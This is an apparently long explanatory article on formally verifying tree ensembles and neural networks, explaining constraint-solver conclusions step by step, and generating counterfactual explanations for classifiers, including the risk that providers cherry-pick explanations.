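| 40 or over, under 50 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

After the first tree, "40 or over" looks most promising, so the search extends it and reaches a complete clique with a score of 2. The only partial clique left, "under 40", can't lead to a score above 0. The maximum is therefore 2, which everyone aged 50 or over receives. If the specification is that the score must never exceed 4, this result proves it, whereas the simple bound of 5 could not. If the limit is 1, a 50-year-old is a counterexample.

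The same trees give a 45-year-old a score of −3, which is a refusal. If the age changes by less than five years, it stays between 40 and 50 and the score stays at −3, so the refusal is robust to changes of that size. If changes of up to six years are allowed, the search finds an approval at age 50, where the score is 2.

With hundreds of trees the search may not finish, but whenever it stops, the highest f among the partial cliques is an upper bound on the true maximum. To get lower bounds as well, Veritas multiplies h by a factor below 1, which favours partial cliques that are nearly complete. It then quickly finds complete ones, each of which corresponds to real inputs that anyone can run through the model. Suppose the search stops with a lower bound of 3.1 and an upper bound of 3.6. These bounds prove that the score never exceeds 4 and refute a limit of 3, but leave any limit between them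 undecided.

### How well it works

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with MERGE, then the leading method for checking the robustness of tree ensembles. MERGE combines trees in pairs, then combines the results, and so on. Each round takes far more work than the last, so MERGE often cannot get past the first few.

In the first experiment, an ensemble had to recognise handwritten digits, using a separate scoring model for each digit. The researchers wanted to know how much every pixel would have to change before a wrong digit could outscore the right one, so they maximised the wrong digit's score minus the right digit's score. Veritas gave a better upper bound than MERGE in all 12,600 calculations, and in 59% of them it reached MERGE's best bound more than 1,000 times faster. The better bounds improved the final estimate of the required change in only 15.5% of cases. In the rest, both methods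 gave the same estimate. In 99% of cases, Veritas could also prove that its estimate was exact.

The second experiment used 2,160 random questions for each of four datasets, with 25 to 500 trees per ensemble and 30 seconds per question. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as MERGE. When it didn't, its upper and lower bounds were usually fairly close together. The gap was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases on three datasets, and in 69% on the fourth, a physics dataset. MERGE's gap was that small in only 3% to 11% of cases on the first three. But MERGE originally produced only upper bounds, and the researchers added a very simple lower bound for this comparison, so a better one might have narrowed its gaps.

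Veritas can also search for surprising behaviour without being given a specific rule to check. One model used the words in a YouTube video's title and description to predict its number of views. Starting with "epic" and "challenge", Veritas found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude. This shows that a few words can dominate the model's prediction, though it is little evidence about real videos.

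### The same task for neural networks

Most networks in verification research consist largely of ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them up. The output is then the distance of x from zero, so its maximum is 1.

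The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the output can't exceed 2. As with the two trees, the bound is too high because it combines two best cases that can't occur together.

One remedy is to split on a unit. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0, and if x is negative, the first unit outputs 0. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the correct maximum. But a network with n undecided units may need up to 2^n cases.

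Another remedy is to track how each unit depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives an upper bound of 1 on the sum, without any splitting. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds like these on a GPU, tightens them as much as possible, and splits units only where the bounds are still too loose. NeuralSAT adds a technique from SAT solvers, learning from each dead end to avoid similar ones.

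### What the latest competition shows

An annual competition tests these tools on the same questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won the main track by solving 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

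That total depends heavily on one set of 1,080 questions about tiny networks. Without it, the share falls to 91%, and the results for individual sets vary much more:

| Networks | Weights | Questions | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
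| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A network's size alone is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the questions about VGG-16 allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves the verifier much less to check. The transformers are small, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The choice of questions also matters, since the people who proposed the transformer and 100-class sets removed the cases that a simple method could prove.

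A less selective test used six image classifiers trained to be robust. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per classifier, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and only 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. But the robust training had made the classifiers less accurate. The two trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, which look small to the eye, classified about 57% of ordinary images correctly and were provably correct under any such change for only about 35%.

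The sentence classifiers decide, for example, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A language model first turns the sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies those numbers. The proof covers only the small network and not the language model, much as a proof in the traffic program doesn't cover the camera. The networks in the competition are all far smaller than modern language models. For example, gpt-oss-120b has more than 700 times as many weights as VGG-16. Proposals to verify whole AI systems would have to make proofs work for networks of that size or find a way to avoid needing them.

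Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, far more than any competitor. This may be real progress, but the set excludes cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go undetected. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that other programs can check, so who or what wrote the verifier would matter less.

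### Are trees easier to verify than networks?

In theory, checking robustness is equally hard for tree ensembles and ReLU networks. Both problems are NP-complete, which means they are NP-hard but a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly. In practice they differ because the models have different structures. Each split in a tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the tree divides the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and an ensemble's output is constant wherever the same boxes overlap. A unit in a network usually combines many inputs, so the regions in which the network is linear have slanted sides, and the output still varies within each region.

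Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, write that exact verification, though computationally demanding, is generally possible for tree ensembles but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. This is a reasonable summary of current practice, but it compares models that do different jobs. Trees work well on tables with perhaps a few dozen features, such as patient records or loan applications, while the networks that verifiers can't handle mostly process images with thousands of pixels. A network with few inputs can be just as feasible to verify. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and the three best tools solved all 186 verification problems for them.

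Some tree ensembles are also hard to verify. Gerlach and colleagues found that verification time grew steeply with both the number and the depth of the trees. They also found that training methods that quickly produced accurate, robust ensembles typically produced ones that were slow to verify. A bank with a table of applicants would do well to choose trees, but it should keep them few and shallow if it wants proofs.

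### Ensembles trained to be easy to verify

A designer can also build the model so that the proof is easy. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) require thresholds for the same feature in different trees to be more than 2k apart, where k is the most an attacker can change each feature. Changing a feature can then cross its thresholds in at most one tree.

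The two trees about age have thresholds of 40 and 50, so they meet this condition for changes of up to four years. A 42-year-old could then appear to be anything from 38 to 46. Within that range, the highest value is 2 in the first tree and −2 in the second. These add up to 0, which is the score of a 38-year-old. Adding up the best leaf of each tree, which gave a misleading bound of 5 earlier, now gives the exact maximum. If changes of six years are possible, the condition fails. A 45-year-old could appear to be 39 or 51, and the sum is 5 again, although the true maximum is 2.

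This reduces an NP-complete problem to one that takes time proportional to the size of the ensemble when the attacker can change each feature by up to k. The problem remains NP-hard if the attacker instead has a total budget to divide among the features, because the attacker must then find the combination of changes that has the most effect within that budget. Calzavara and colleagues solve this version with a method that is fast as long as the budget is a fairly small whole number of units.

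They tested the ensembles on two sets of images and one of spam web pages, each with two classes. The restriction did not reduce accuracy against the first kind of attacker, and reduced it by at most 3 percentage points against the second. Checking 500 images of clothing took 4 seconds, compared with 3,448 seconds for an existing verifier on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On handwritten digits, though, the existing verifier was at least as fast against the first kind of attacker.

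Faster verification also made the results more precise. With 10 seconds per web page, the existing verifier could establish only that an ordinary ensemble was robust on between 61% and 97% of pages. For the restricted ensemble, the share of robust pages could be determined exactly, and it was 96%.

The designer has to choose k before training, and the shortcut works only for changes up to that size. The shortcut doesn't obviously help with the regulator's rule about income, which compares applicants whose incomes may be far apart. It doesn't make the model readable either, since an ensemble of this kind can still have hundreds of trees.

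### Verifying a network with logic attached

A neurosymbolic model raises a further problem, because a small change to the image can alter several concepts at once, and the logic then combines them. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, studied this for models that reason with probabilities, as DeepProbLog does. In their main example, one network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The compiled circuit calculates the probability that the car obeys it:

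P(rule obeyed) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front))

The model counts as robust on an image if this probability stays above 0.5 whatever small change someone makes to the pixels.

Suppose a verifier has established that such changes keep "accelerate" between 0.2 and 0.4, "red light" between 0.5 and 0.7, and "car in front" between 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest and highest results must occur where each probability is at one end of its range. With three probabilities there are eight combinations to try, and the results range from 0.612 to 0.83. With 50 there would be about 10^15 combinations. If the formula hasn't been compiled, each combination also requires a weighted model count, which is #P-hard. Manginas and colleagues prove that the whole task is NP^#P-hard, which roughly means a hard search in which checking one candidate is itself a hard counting problem.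 Compiling the formula into a circuit once removes the hard counting, but the search remains NP-hard for every image.

They treat the networks and the circuit as one long calculation and apply interval bound propagation from the pixels to the final probability. This works because the circuit contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, which existing network verifiers can handle. In the example, the method gives a range of 0.606 to 0.86. This is slightly too wide, because the method combines the lowest probability of braking with the lowest probability of accelerating, although the two must add up to 1. The lower end is still above 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

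The researchers first tested this on sums of handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.001. With two digits, both the fast method and one that handled the logic exactly proved 90.6% of sums robust. With five digits, the fast method proved 76.7% and the exact one 78.3%. With five digits and larger pixel changes, the exact method didn't finish any sums in 72 hours.

Most of the decline from two digits to five occurs because more digits have to pass, not because of the logic. If each digit passes the test 95.2% of the time, two digits both pass 90.6% of the time and five all pass about 78% of the time, which is very close to what the exact method found. The approximation in the logic layer lowered the result by only another 1.6 points.

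The driving test used real dashcam images and took less than a tenth of a second per image, but its guarantees are very weak:

| Largest change to a pixel | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest change in the table is only a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record (about 0.004). Interval bounds are loose and a failed proof is not a counterexample, so the 0% doesn't mean that such tiny changes fool the model. Manginas and colleagues suggest using tighter bounds or networks trained for verification, and either would probably do much better.

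Adding logic therefore makes the calculation harder in principle, but in these tests the networks were the main obstacle. Properties that concern only the concepts can be easier to prove with a logic layer, because reading the rules may be enough, as with the rule books of concept-based memory reasoning. Such proofs are useful only if the network has learned the right concepts.

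## Explaining a constraint solver's conclusions step by step

Like a verifier, a constraint solver can prove something without giving a reason a person could follow. A user describes a task as a set of variables, such as who works each shift, and constraints on their values. The solver finds values that satisfy every constraint or proves that none exist. Tias Guns's Python library CPMpy translates such constraints for different solvers. According to the *Proceedings of the 2026 XCSP3 Competition* (2026), CPMpy now has a Proof of Concept grant from the European Research Council in addition to CHAT-Opt.

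Suppose a hospital ward has three constraints:

1. Anna or Ben works the night shift (A or B).
2. Anna does not work the night shift (not A).
3. If Ben works the night shift, Chloe works the next morning ((not B) or C).

The solver concludes that Chloe works in the morning. Without a reason, this conclusion doesn't help Chloe, who wanted the morning off, or the ward manager, who may know that Anna would agree to swap and needs to find out whether that would make a difference. Anyone can work out the reason from three constraints, but real problems can have thousands.

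### Small steps with a cost

Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020), in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, break a constraint solver's conclusion into a sequence of small steps. Each step derives at least one new fact from a few constraints and the facts already known. A cost function gives each step a score that is meant to reflect how hard it is for a person to follow. The algorithm looks for the lowest-scoring next step, adds its conclusion to the known facts, and repeats until nothing new follows.

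For the ward, we give each constraint in a step a weight of 60 and each known fact a weight of 1. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2023) uses these weights for most of its puzzles.

| Explanation | Conclusion | Reasons | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Chloe works the morning | Constraints 1, 2 and 3 | 180 |
| Two steps, first | Ben works the night | Constraints 1 and 2 | 120 |
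| Two steps, second | Chloe works the morning | Constraint 3 and the fact about Ben | 61 |

The two steps cost 181 in total, so adding up the costs would slightly favour the single step, which costs 180. The two-step explanation is better if we compare the highest step cost (120 versus 180) or the average (90.5 versus 180). Bogaerts and colleagues suggest these two measures but point out that the maximum ignores how many difficult steps there are, and that trivial extra steps can lower the average. The algorithm would add a trivial step here by first turning constraint 2 into the fact that Anna is off, at a cost of 60, which reduces the cost of deriving Ben's shift from 120 to 61.

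### From a contradiction to an explanation

To explain a fact, the algorithm assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. If Ben does not work the night shift, constraints 1 and 2 can't both hold. The assumption and these two constraints form a minimal unsatisfiable subset, meaning that they can't all be true but any two of them can. Removing the assumption leaves constraints 1 and 2, which explain why Ben works the night shift. Every explanation with no superfluous parts corresponds to a minimal unsatisfiable subset in this way, and vice versa.

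A minimal subset does not always have the lowest cost. In the two-step version, once Ben's shift is known, the assumption that Chloe is off contradicts constraint 3 and the fact about Ben, which have a combined cost of 61. It also contradicts the three original constraints, which have a combined cost of 180. Nothing can be left out of either subset, so an ordinary algorithm might return the one with a cost of 180.

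Gamba and colleagues find the cheapest subset with the help of hitting sets. If a group of statements can all be true together, any contradiction must involve at least one statement outside the group. Each such group therefore yields a list of statements, at least one of which the explanation has to include. A hitting set contains at least one statement from every list. The algorithm proposes the cheapest hitting set, checks whether it is contradictory, and adds another list if it isn't:

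| Round | Cheapest candidate | Can it all be true? | The explanation must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chloe is off | Yes, if only Ben works the night | Constraint 3 |
| 2 | Chloe is off; constraint 3 | Yes, if nobody works the night | Constraint 1 or the fact about Ben |
| 3 | Chloe is off; constraint 3; the fact about Ben | No | Nothing further |

The situation in round 1 violates only constraint 3, and the one in round 2 violates only constraint 1 and the fact about Ben. The fact has a lower weight than the constraint, so the algorithm tries it first. The candidate in round 3 is contradictory, and no contradiction can have a lower total weight, because every contradiction must meet the same requirements.

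### Results on puzzles

Bogaerts and colleagues tested their original method on ten logic-grid puzzles. In one of them, the solver has to work out which pasta, sauce and price belong to each of four diners. Besides the clues, the puzzle has implicit rules, such as that each diner has exactly one sauce. The explanations had 83 to 122 steps. In every puzzle, about 75% to 85% of the steps used just one implicit rule, and no step needed two clues.

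Some steps were still hard to follow, usually because they combined a clue with several implicit rules. For these, the method generated nested explanations, which are short proofs by contradiction averaging between two and four steps. One proof assumes that farfalle costs 8 dollars, derives that rotini must then cost 16, and shows that this contradicts a clue.

The earlier code took between 15 minutes and a few hours to explain a whole puzzle. With optimal subsets, Gamba and colleagues needed between 23 and 286 seconds, and the first step was ready within four seconds. Some of this improvement may come from better software and hardware, since the earlier code was not optimised for speed. On a larger collection of 403 puzzles, including Sudokus, the best version explained 311 completely within an hour each. A method that used ordinary minimal subsets also explained 311, but it often missed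 very easy steps.

### Explaining why there is no solution

These puzzles have only one solution, so every part of it follows from the clues, but a rostering problem may have several. If Chloe could just as well have had the morning off, no sequence of steps can derive her morning shift, because the solver picked one valid roster out of several. The method can still explain why a set of constraints allows no valid roster. It can also explain why a roster is the cheapest possible. The user adds a constraint requiring a cheaper one, and the steps show why that is impossible.

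Many facts that follow from an impossible set of constraints have nothing to do with the conflict, so an explanation can easily become too long. Bleukx, Devriendt and colleagues (2023), in *Simplifying Step-Wise Explanation Sequences*, illustrate this with five whole numbers. The numbers x and y lie between 1 and 3, and z, v and w lie between 0 and 3. The constraints are x + y + z ≥ 7, x + y + w ≤ 4, x ≤ v and v + z ≤ 3. Three steps are enough to show that they conflict:

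1. The second constraint limits x + y to 4, so the first one forces z to be 3.
2. Since x is at least 1, v is also at least 1.
3. Then v + z is at least 4, but the last constraint limits it to 3.

Another sequence starts by deriving that z is not 0, a fact that no later step uses. The paper's algorithms remove such steps and split or simplify others that are needlessly complex.

A solver's proof log already contains a chain of inferences from the constraints to the conflict. In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) turn this log into an explanation a person can read. They remove steps about variables that the modelling software added, replace the solver's internal constraints with the ones the user wrote, and delete steps that nothing depends on. They then keep only steps that draw a conclusion about a single variable,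 and add the reasons for each removed step to the later steps that relied on it. In an optional last stage, they look for the smallest set of reasons for each step.

They tested this on factory schedules with impossible deadlines, unsolvable Sudokus, and constraint models with a deliberate mistake. The table gives the average number of steps and, in brackets, the average number of constraints in the most complex step:

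| Method | Factory schedules | Sudokus | Faulty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof log, without the last stage | 24.3 (2.7) | 85.9 (7.5) | 11.5 (3.5) |
| Proof log, with the last stage | 2.2 (1.0) | 62.6 (3.4) | 8.6 (2.0) |
| Simplification method from 2023 | 2.1 (1.0) | 37.2 (1.2) | 7.3 (1.4) |

Without the last stage, the new method was about 100 times faster than the one from 2023, and even its slowest variant was at least 10 times faster. The older method ran out of time or memory on 29 of the 102 faulty models, which the table leaves out. The paper describes the best new explanations as similar in quality to the old ones. This is fair for the schedules, but the new Sudoku explanations were about two-thirds longer.

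Problems that require a lot of trial and error are harder to explain. In *Towards Step-Wise Explanations of Large Search Trees*, Bleukx, Stuckey and Guns (2026) report that concise explanations are often still possible for these problems. However, some explanations consist of proofs nested many levels deep, and the result depends on which proof the solver produced.

### What people find easy

The costs of 60 and 1 are the researchers' guesses about what people find difficult. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) give an example where the number of reasons is a poor measure of difficulty. One way to fill a Sudoku cell uses four known cells and three rules, and another uses eight known cells and one rule. The first has fewer reasons, but the researchers consider the second easier to understand.

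Their method therefore learns the weights by showing a user pairs of steps and asking which is better. After each answer, it updates the weight of every feature:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature in the rejected step − feature in the preferred step)

Suppose known cells and rules both start with a weight of 1, so the two steps cost 7 and 9, and the user prefers the step that costs 9. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight of a known cell falls to 1 + 0.2 × (4 − 8) = 0.2, and the weight of a rule rises to 1 + 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 1.4. The preferred step now costs 3 and the other costs 5. The actual method uses more detailed features, such as whether a rule concerns a row or a column. It also favours pairs of steps that differ in features it has rarely compared or that seem important.

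Thirty people tried it on Sudokus. After 10 comparisons, they still chose the step with the fewest reasons more often than the learned one (52% versus 25%). After 30 comparisons, they chose the learned step 70.7% of the time, compared with 44.8% for an older learning method, and further training hardly changed this. Each participant judged around 400 pairs, which took 45 to 90 minutes. The study measured which steps people preferred, not whether the steps helped them solve a Sudoku or spot a mistake.

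The length of an explanation also matters. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 participants compared explanations of scheduling decisions and clearly preferred the shorter ones, and the preference grew with the difference in length. Few people are likely to read all 120 steps of a logic-grid explanation, but someone who is stuck may need only the next step.

### When the constraints are wrong

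A step-wise explanation can follow from the constraints and still be wrong about the real problem if the constraints misdescribe it. This nearly happened in the logic-grid experiments, where software had translated most of the clues into logic. According to a footnote in the 2021 version of *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, the researchers found and fixed a translation error in one of the ten puzzles.

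Such errors matter more when a language model writes the constraints. In *DCP-Bench-Open*, Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025) gave seven language models descriptions of 164 problems and checked whether the resulting constraint models produced correct solutions. The best scores without worked examples or retries were 75% with OR-Tools, a Python interface to Google's solvers, about 70% with CPMpy, and 57% with MiniZinc, a specialised modelling language. Methods such as adding solved examples to the prompt, or generating several constraint models and choosing the most common solution, raised the best score to 91%. These language models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

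Some failures were easy to detect because the program crashed or ran out of time. In others, called modelling errors, the program ran but gave a wrong answer or none. Asking a language model to check and correct its own work sometimes replaced detectable errors with modelling errors. For Kimi K2, detectable errors fell from 37 to 16, but modelling errors rose from 17 to 31. Both fell for GPT-5.1. Ordinary software tests are of limited use here because the tester would have to know a correct solution in advance. A constraint model can also work on the data in the prompt but fail on other data, and accuracy was significantly lower when Michailidis and colleagues tested for this.

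*CP-Agent* (2025) presents a system in which a language model runs its constraint model and revises it based on the solver's feedback. This can catch crashes and accidental contradictions. But the solver receives only the constraints, so it can't detect one that misstates what the user wanted.

A step-wise explanation gives the user a chance to notice errors in the constraints. Suppose the ward manager had asked that Chloe *not* work the morning after Ben's night shift, and the language model dropped the "not". The explanation would include the step "Ben works the night shift, so Chloe works the next morning", and the manager would probably see the mistake. A missing constraint is harder to find this way. If the language model had left out the fact that Chloe is on holiday, every step would look reasonable, and none would mention the holiday.

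## Explaining a classifier's decision with a counterfactual

A constraint solver can trace a conclusion back to constraints that people wrote, but a classifier often contains only weights or hundreds of trees. A counterfactual explanation gives a smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision, without describing the inside of the model.

In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) developed the idea for web pages. Advertisers wanted to keep their ads away from pornography and hate speech, and the classifiers that screened the pages could depend on tens of thousands of words or more. Martens and Provost defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the page's class. For one page classed as adult content, the set had six words, including "erotic", "adult" and, more surprisingly, "welcome". Some adult sites open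 with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

Martens and Provost did not intend the method for uses, such as many applications of credit scoring, in which people must understand every decision a model might make. Loans have nevertheless become the usual example. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the legal case in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They proposed describing the "closest possible world" in which the person would have got a better result, which a company can do without revealing how its model works. They also thought that several different counterfactuals might often help more than the closest one.

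### Removing words until the class changes

Suppose a classifier looks for gambling pages. It adds up the weights of the words on a page, plus a fixed bias of −1.5, and classes the page as gambling if the score is above zero. One page contains "casino" (weight 1.2), "jackpot" (0.9) and "bonus" (0.4):

| Words removed | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | gambling |
| casino | −0.2 | other |
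| jackpot | 0.1 | gambling |
| bonus | 0.6 | gambling |
| jackpot and bonus | −0.3 | other |

The search algorithm, SEDC (pronounced "set see"), first tries removing each word on its own. Here removing "casino" is enough, so the search can stop. If no single word were enough, SEDC would keep the removal that lowered the score most and try removing a second word as well.

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions Made by AI Systems*, Fernandez-Loria, Provost and Han (2022) require an explanation to be irreducible, meaning that changing everything in the set changes the decision but changing only part of it does not. "Casino" meets this condition, and so does "jackpot" together with "bonus". "Casino" together with "bonus" does not, because removing "casino" alone changes the decision.

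The software therefore has two correct explanations and needs a reason to prefer one. The shorter one is easier to read. But if the page is a review of the film *Casino Royale*, its owner can't drop the word "casino", so the longer explanation would be more useful.

### Borrowing values from a similar person

An applicant's income or age can't be removed the way a word can, so in tabular data SEDC replaces a value with the average or the most common one. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) instead takes the new values from a real person.

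NICE first finds the applicant's nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar person in the training data whom the model correctly put in the other class. To measure similarity, it adds up the differences between the two people on each feature. A numerical difference counts as a fraction of that feature's range in the data, and a difference in category counts as 1. NICE then copies the neighbour's values into the application one at a time until the decision changes.

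Suppose a bank approves scores above zero and has given an applicant −0.4. The neighbour has a permanent contract instead of a temporary one, earns 400 euros more a month and owes 3,000 euros less. If incomes in the data span 4,000 euros and debts span 20,000, these are the possible first steps:

| Value copied | New score | Gain | Distance | Gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent contract | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
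| Higher income | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Lower debts | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.3 |

One version of NICE aims for sparsity, meaning few changed features. It picks the change with the largest gain, here the permanent contract, which is enough for an approval. Another version aims for proximity, meaning a short total distance, and picks the change with the largest gain per unit of distance. It copies the income first and then the debts, which brings the score to 0.1 if the gains can be added together. The same applicant could therefore hear "get a permanent contract" or "earn 400 euros more and owe 3,000 euros less".

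A third version is designed for plausibility, meaning that the changed application should resemble real ones. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an application and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests an unusual combination of values. The reward for each swap is the gain in score multiplied by the drop in this error. As published, this formula also gives a positive reward to a swap that lowers the score and raises the error. The simplest version of NICE skips the search and returns the neighbour unchanged.

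NICE always finds an explanation, because copying all the neighbour's values reproduces the neighbour, whom the model approves. But it doesn't always find the smallest change. It can only copy whole values, so the explanation would be to pay off 3,000 euros even if 1,600 were enough. It also never undoes a swap that a later one has made unnecessary. A verifier such as Veritas could prove that no smaller change works, but the search would take longer.

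### Coverage, speed and trade-offs

Brughmans and colleagues compared the four versions of NICE with six other methods on 40 public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and a neural network and tried to explain 200 decisions per model with every method, for a total of 160,000 attempts. The table gives some of the results for the random forests. The ranks run from 1 (best) to 10, and the last column gives the share of explanations that also changed the neural network's decision.

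| Method | Coverage | Average time | Sparsity rank | Plausibility rank | Also worked on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, neighbour unchanged | 100% | 0.06 s | 4.7 | 2.9 | 81% |
| NICE, sparsity | 100% | 0.6 s | 1.3 | 4.1 | 64% |
| NICE, proximity | 100% | 0.9 s | 1.9 | 4.1 | 63% |
| NICE, plausibility | 100% | 2.1 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 70% |
| SEDC | 72% | 1.5 s | 3.3 | 5.2 | 50% |
| DiCE | 63% | 34 min | 4.1 | 6.4 | 76% |

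Coverage is the share of decisions for which a method found any explanation. It matters if the law requires a reason for every refusal. With two classes, SEDC always finds an explanation for decisions in one of them, so its coverage is better than it looks. SEDC may be enough for a bank if that class is refusals. Speed matters in places like Belgian customs, which handles about 9.5 declarations a second and could use explanations to show officers what looks suspicious about a shipment.

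The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. When a method found no explanation, the researchers also gave it the worst rank for quality, so the quality ranks partly measure coverage. They also ran DiCE, which is designed to produce several diverse counterfactuals, without access to the model's gradients. Gradient access could have made it much faster on the neural networks.

NICE involves a trade-off between readability and robustness. The sparsest explanations were easy to read, but more than a third of them failed on the second model. An applicant could follow such advice for a year and still be refused because the bank had retrained its model. Copying the whole neighbour is safer, but it changes almost every feature and so explains little about the decision.

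The Antwerp group also extended SEDC to images. The software divides a picture into patches and hides patches until the class changes, so the explanation is a set of patches instead of a set of words. Each hidden patch has to be replaced with something, such as a grey or blurred patch. The replacement may be unlike the images the network was trained on, and the class could change for that reason.

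### How a provider can pick a convenient explanation

A decision usually has several correct explanations, and different methods find different ones. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, call this the disagreement problem and illustrate it with a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. SEDC changed only the applicant's bank account status, and DiCE changed only the amount of other investments. A third method changed all 14 features, including sex. By switching methods, a bank could include any feature it liked in the explanation. Brughmans, Melis and Martens found on several datasets that a provider can often also exclude a chosen feature.

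A 2021 Antwerp benchmark by de Oliveira and Martens found that several algorithms gave inconsistent results when rerun on the same model and input, so even without switching methods, a provider can repeat the search until it gets an explanation it likes. A bank facing a discrimination complaint has a reason to do this, unlike an engineer debugging the company's own model. Every explanation the bank gives could still pass the test of changing the application and running the model again.

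In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) assume that a provider has a set of available explanations and a rule for ranking them. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not at the top of that ranking.

In one of their examples, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary contract and an income of 25,000 euros. Two of the changes that would have led to an approval are:

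- an income of 28,000 euros, and being a man
- an income of 26,000 euros, a permanent contract, and being 31

A bank that ranks explanations by the number of changes should give her the first explanation. If it gives her the second to hide the role of sex, it is cherry-picking. But it could claim afterwards that it ranks by distance. With one standard way of scaling the features, the second explanation is closer than the first (1.025 versus 1.044), so the bank's choice looks correct. Both rules are reasonable, and an auditor can't tell that the bank chose its rule after seeing the results.

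Hinns and colleagues then tested how much an auditor could find out with the provider's code. Their fictional provider claimed to prefer few changes but secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor found nothing in the first ten cases, but among the first 100, eight explanations had more changes than necessary. This evidence becomes weak if the auditor doesn't know the random seeds, because in 25 of 100 comparisons, the searches that avoided sensitive features gave explanations with fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones. Someone who has only the explanations, without the code, has practically no chance of proving anything.

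Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. A regulator could, for instance, require banks to fix the method, random seeds and ranking rule before they explain any decisions. This would help, but a bank could still try many procedures in private and register the most flattering one.

An auditor who can run the model can test for discrimination more directly by changing the sex on every application and seeing which decisions change. For a tree ensemble, a verifier can extend the test to all possible applicants. Neither test depends on what the bank chooses to disclose, but both miss discrimination through other features that correlate with sex.

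### Privacy, and advice that people can use

NICE, the method developed by Brughmans and colleagues, may disclose private data, although they write that counterfactuals let companies explain decisions without doing so. The simplest version of NICE gives the applicant another customer's complete record, and the other versions copy some of that customer's values. If the applicant recognises the person from their age, job and postcode, the record may also reveal their income and debts. Antwerp researchers have studied this as an "explanation linkage attack". One remedy is to give ranges that fit several customers instead of the exact values of one.

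*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that counterfactuals can reveal enough about a company's secret model for people to copy or game it.

Some explanations are useless as advice because nobody can act on them. A loan applicant can't become younger or wait until they are 140. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a more general gap between a model's features and actions in the real world. For example, an applicant may need a new job to earn 400 euros more, but changing jobs also resets their years with the current employer. If the model uses that feature too, following the advice could lead to another refusal.

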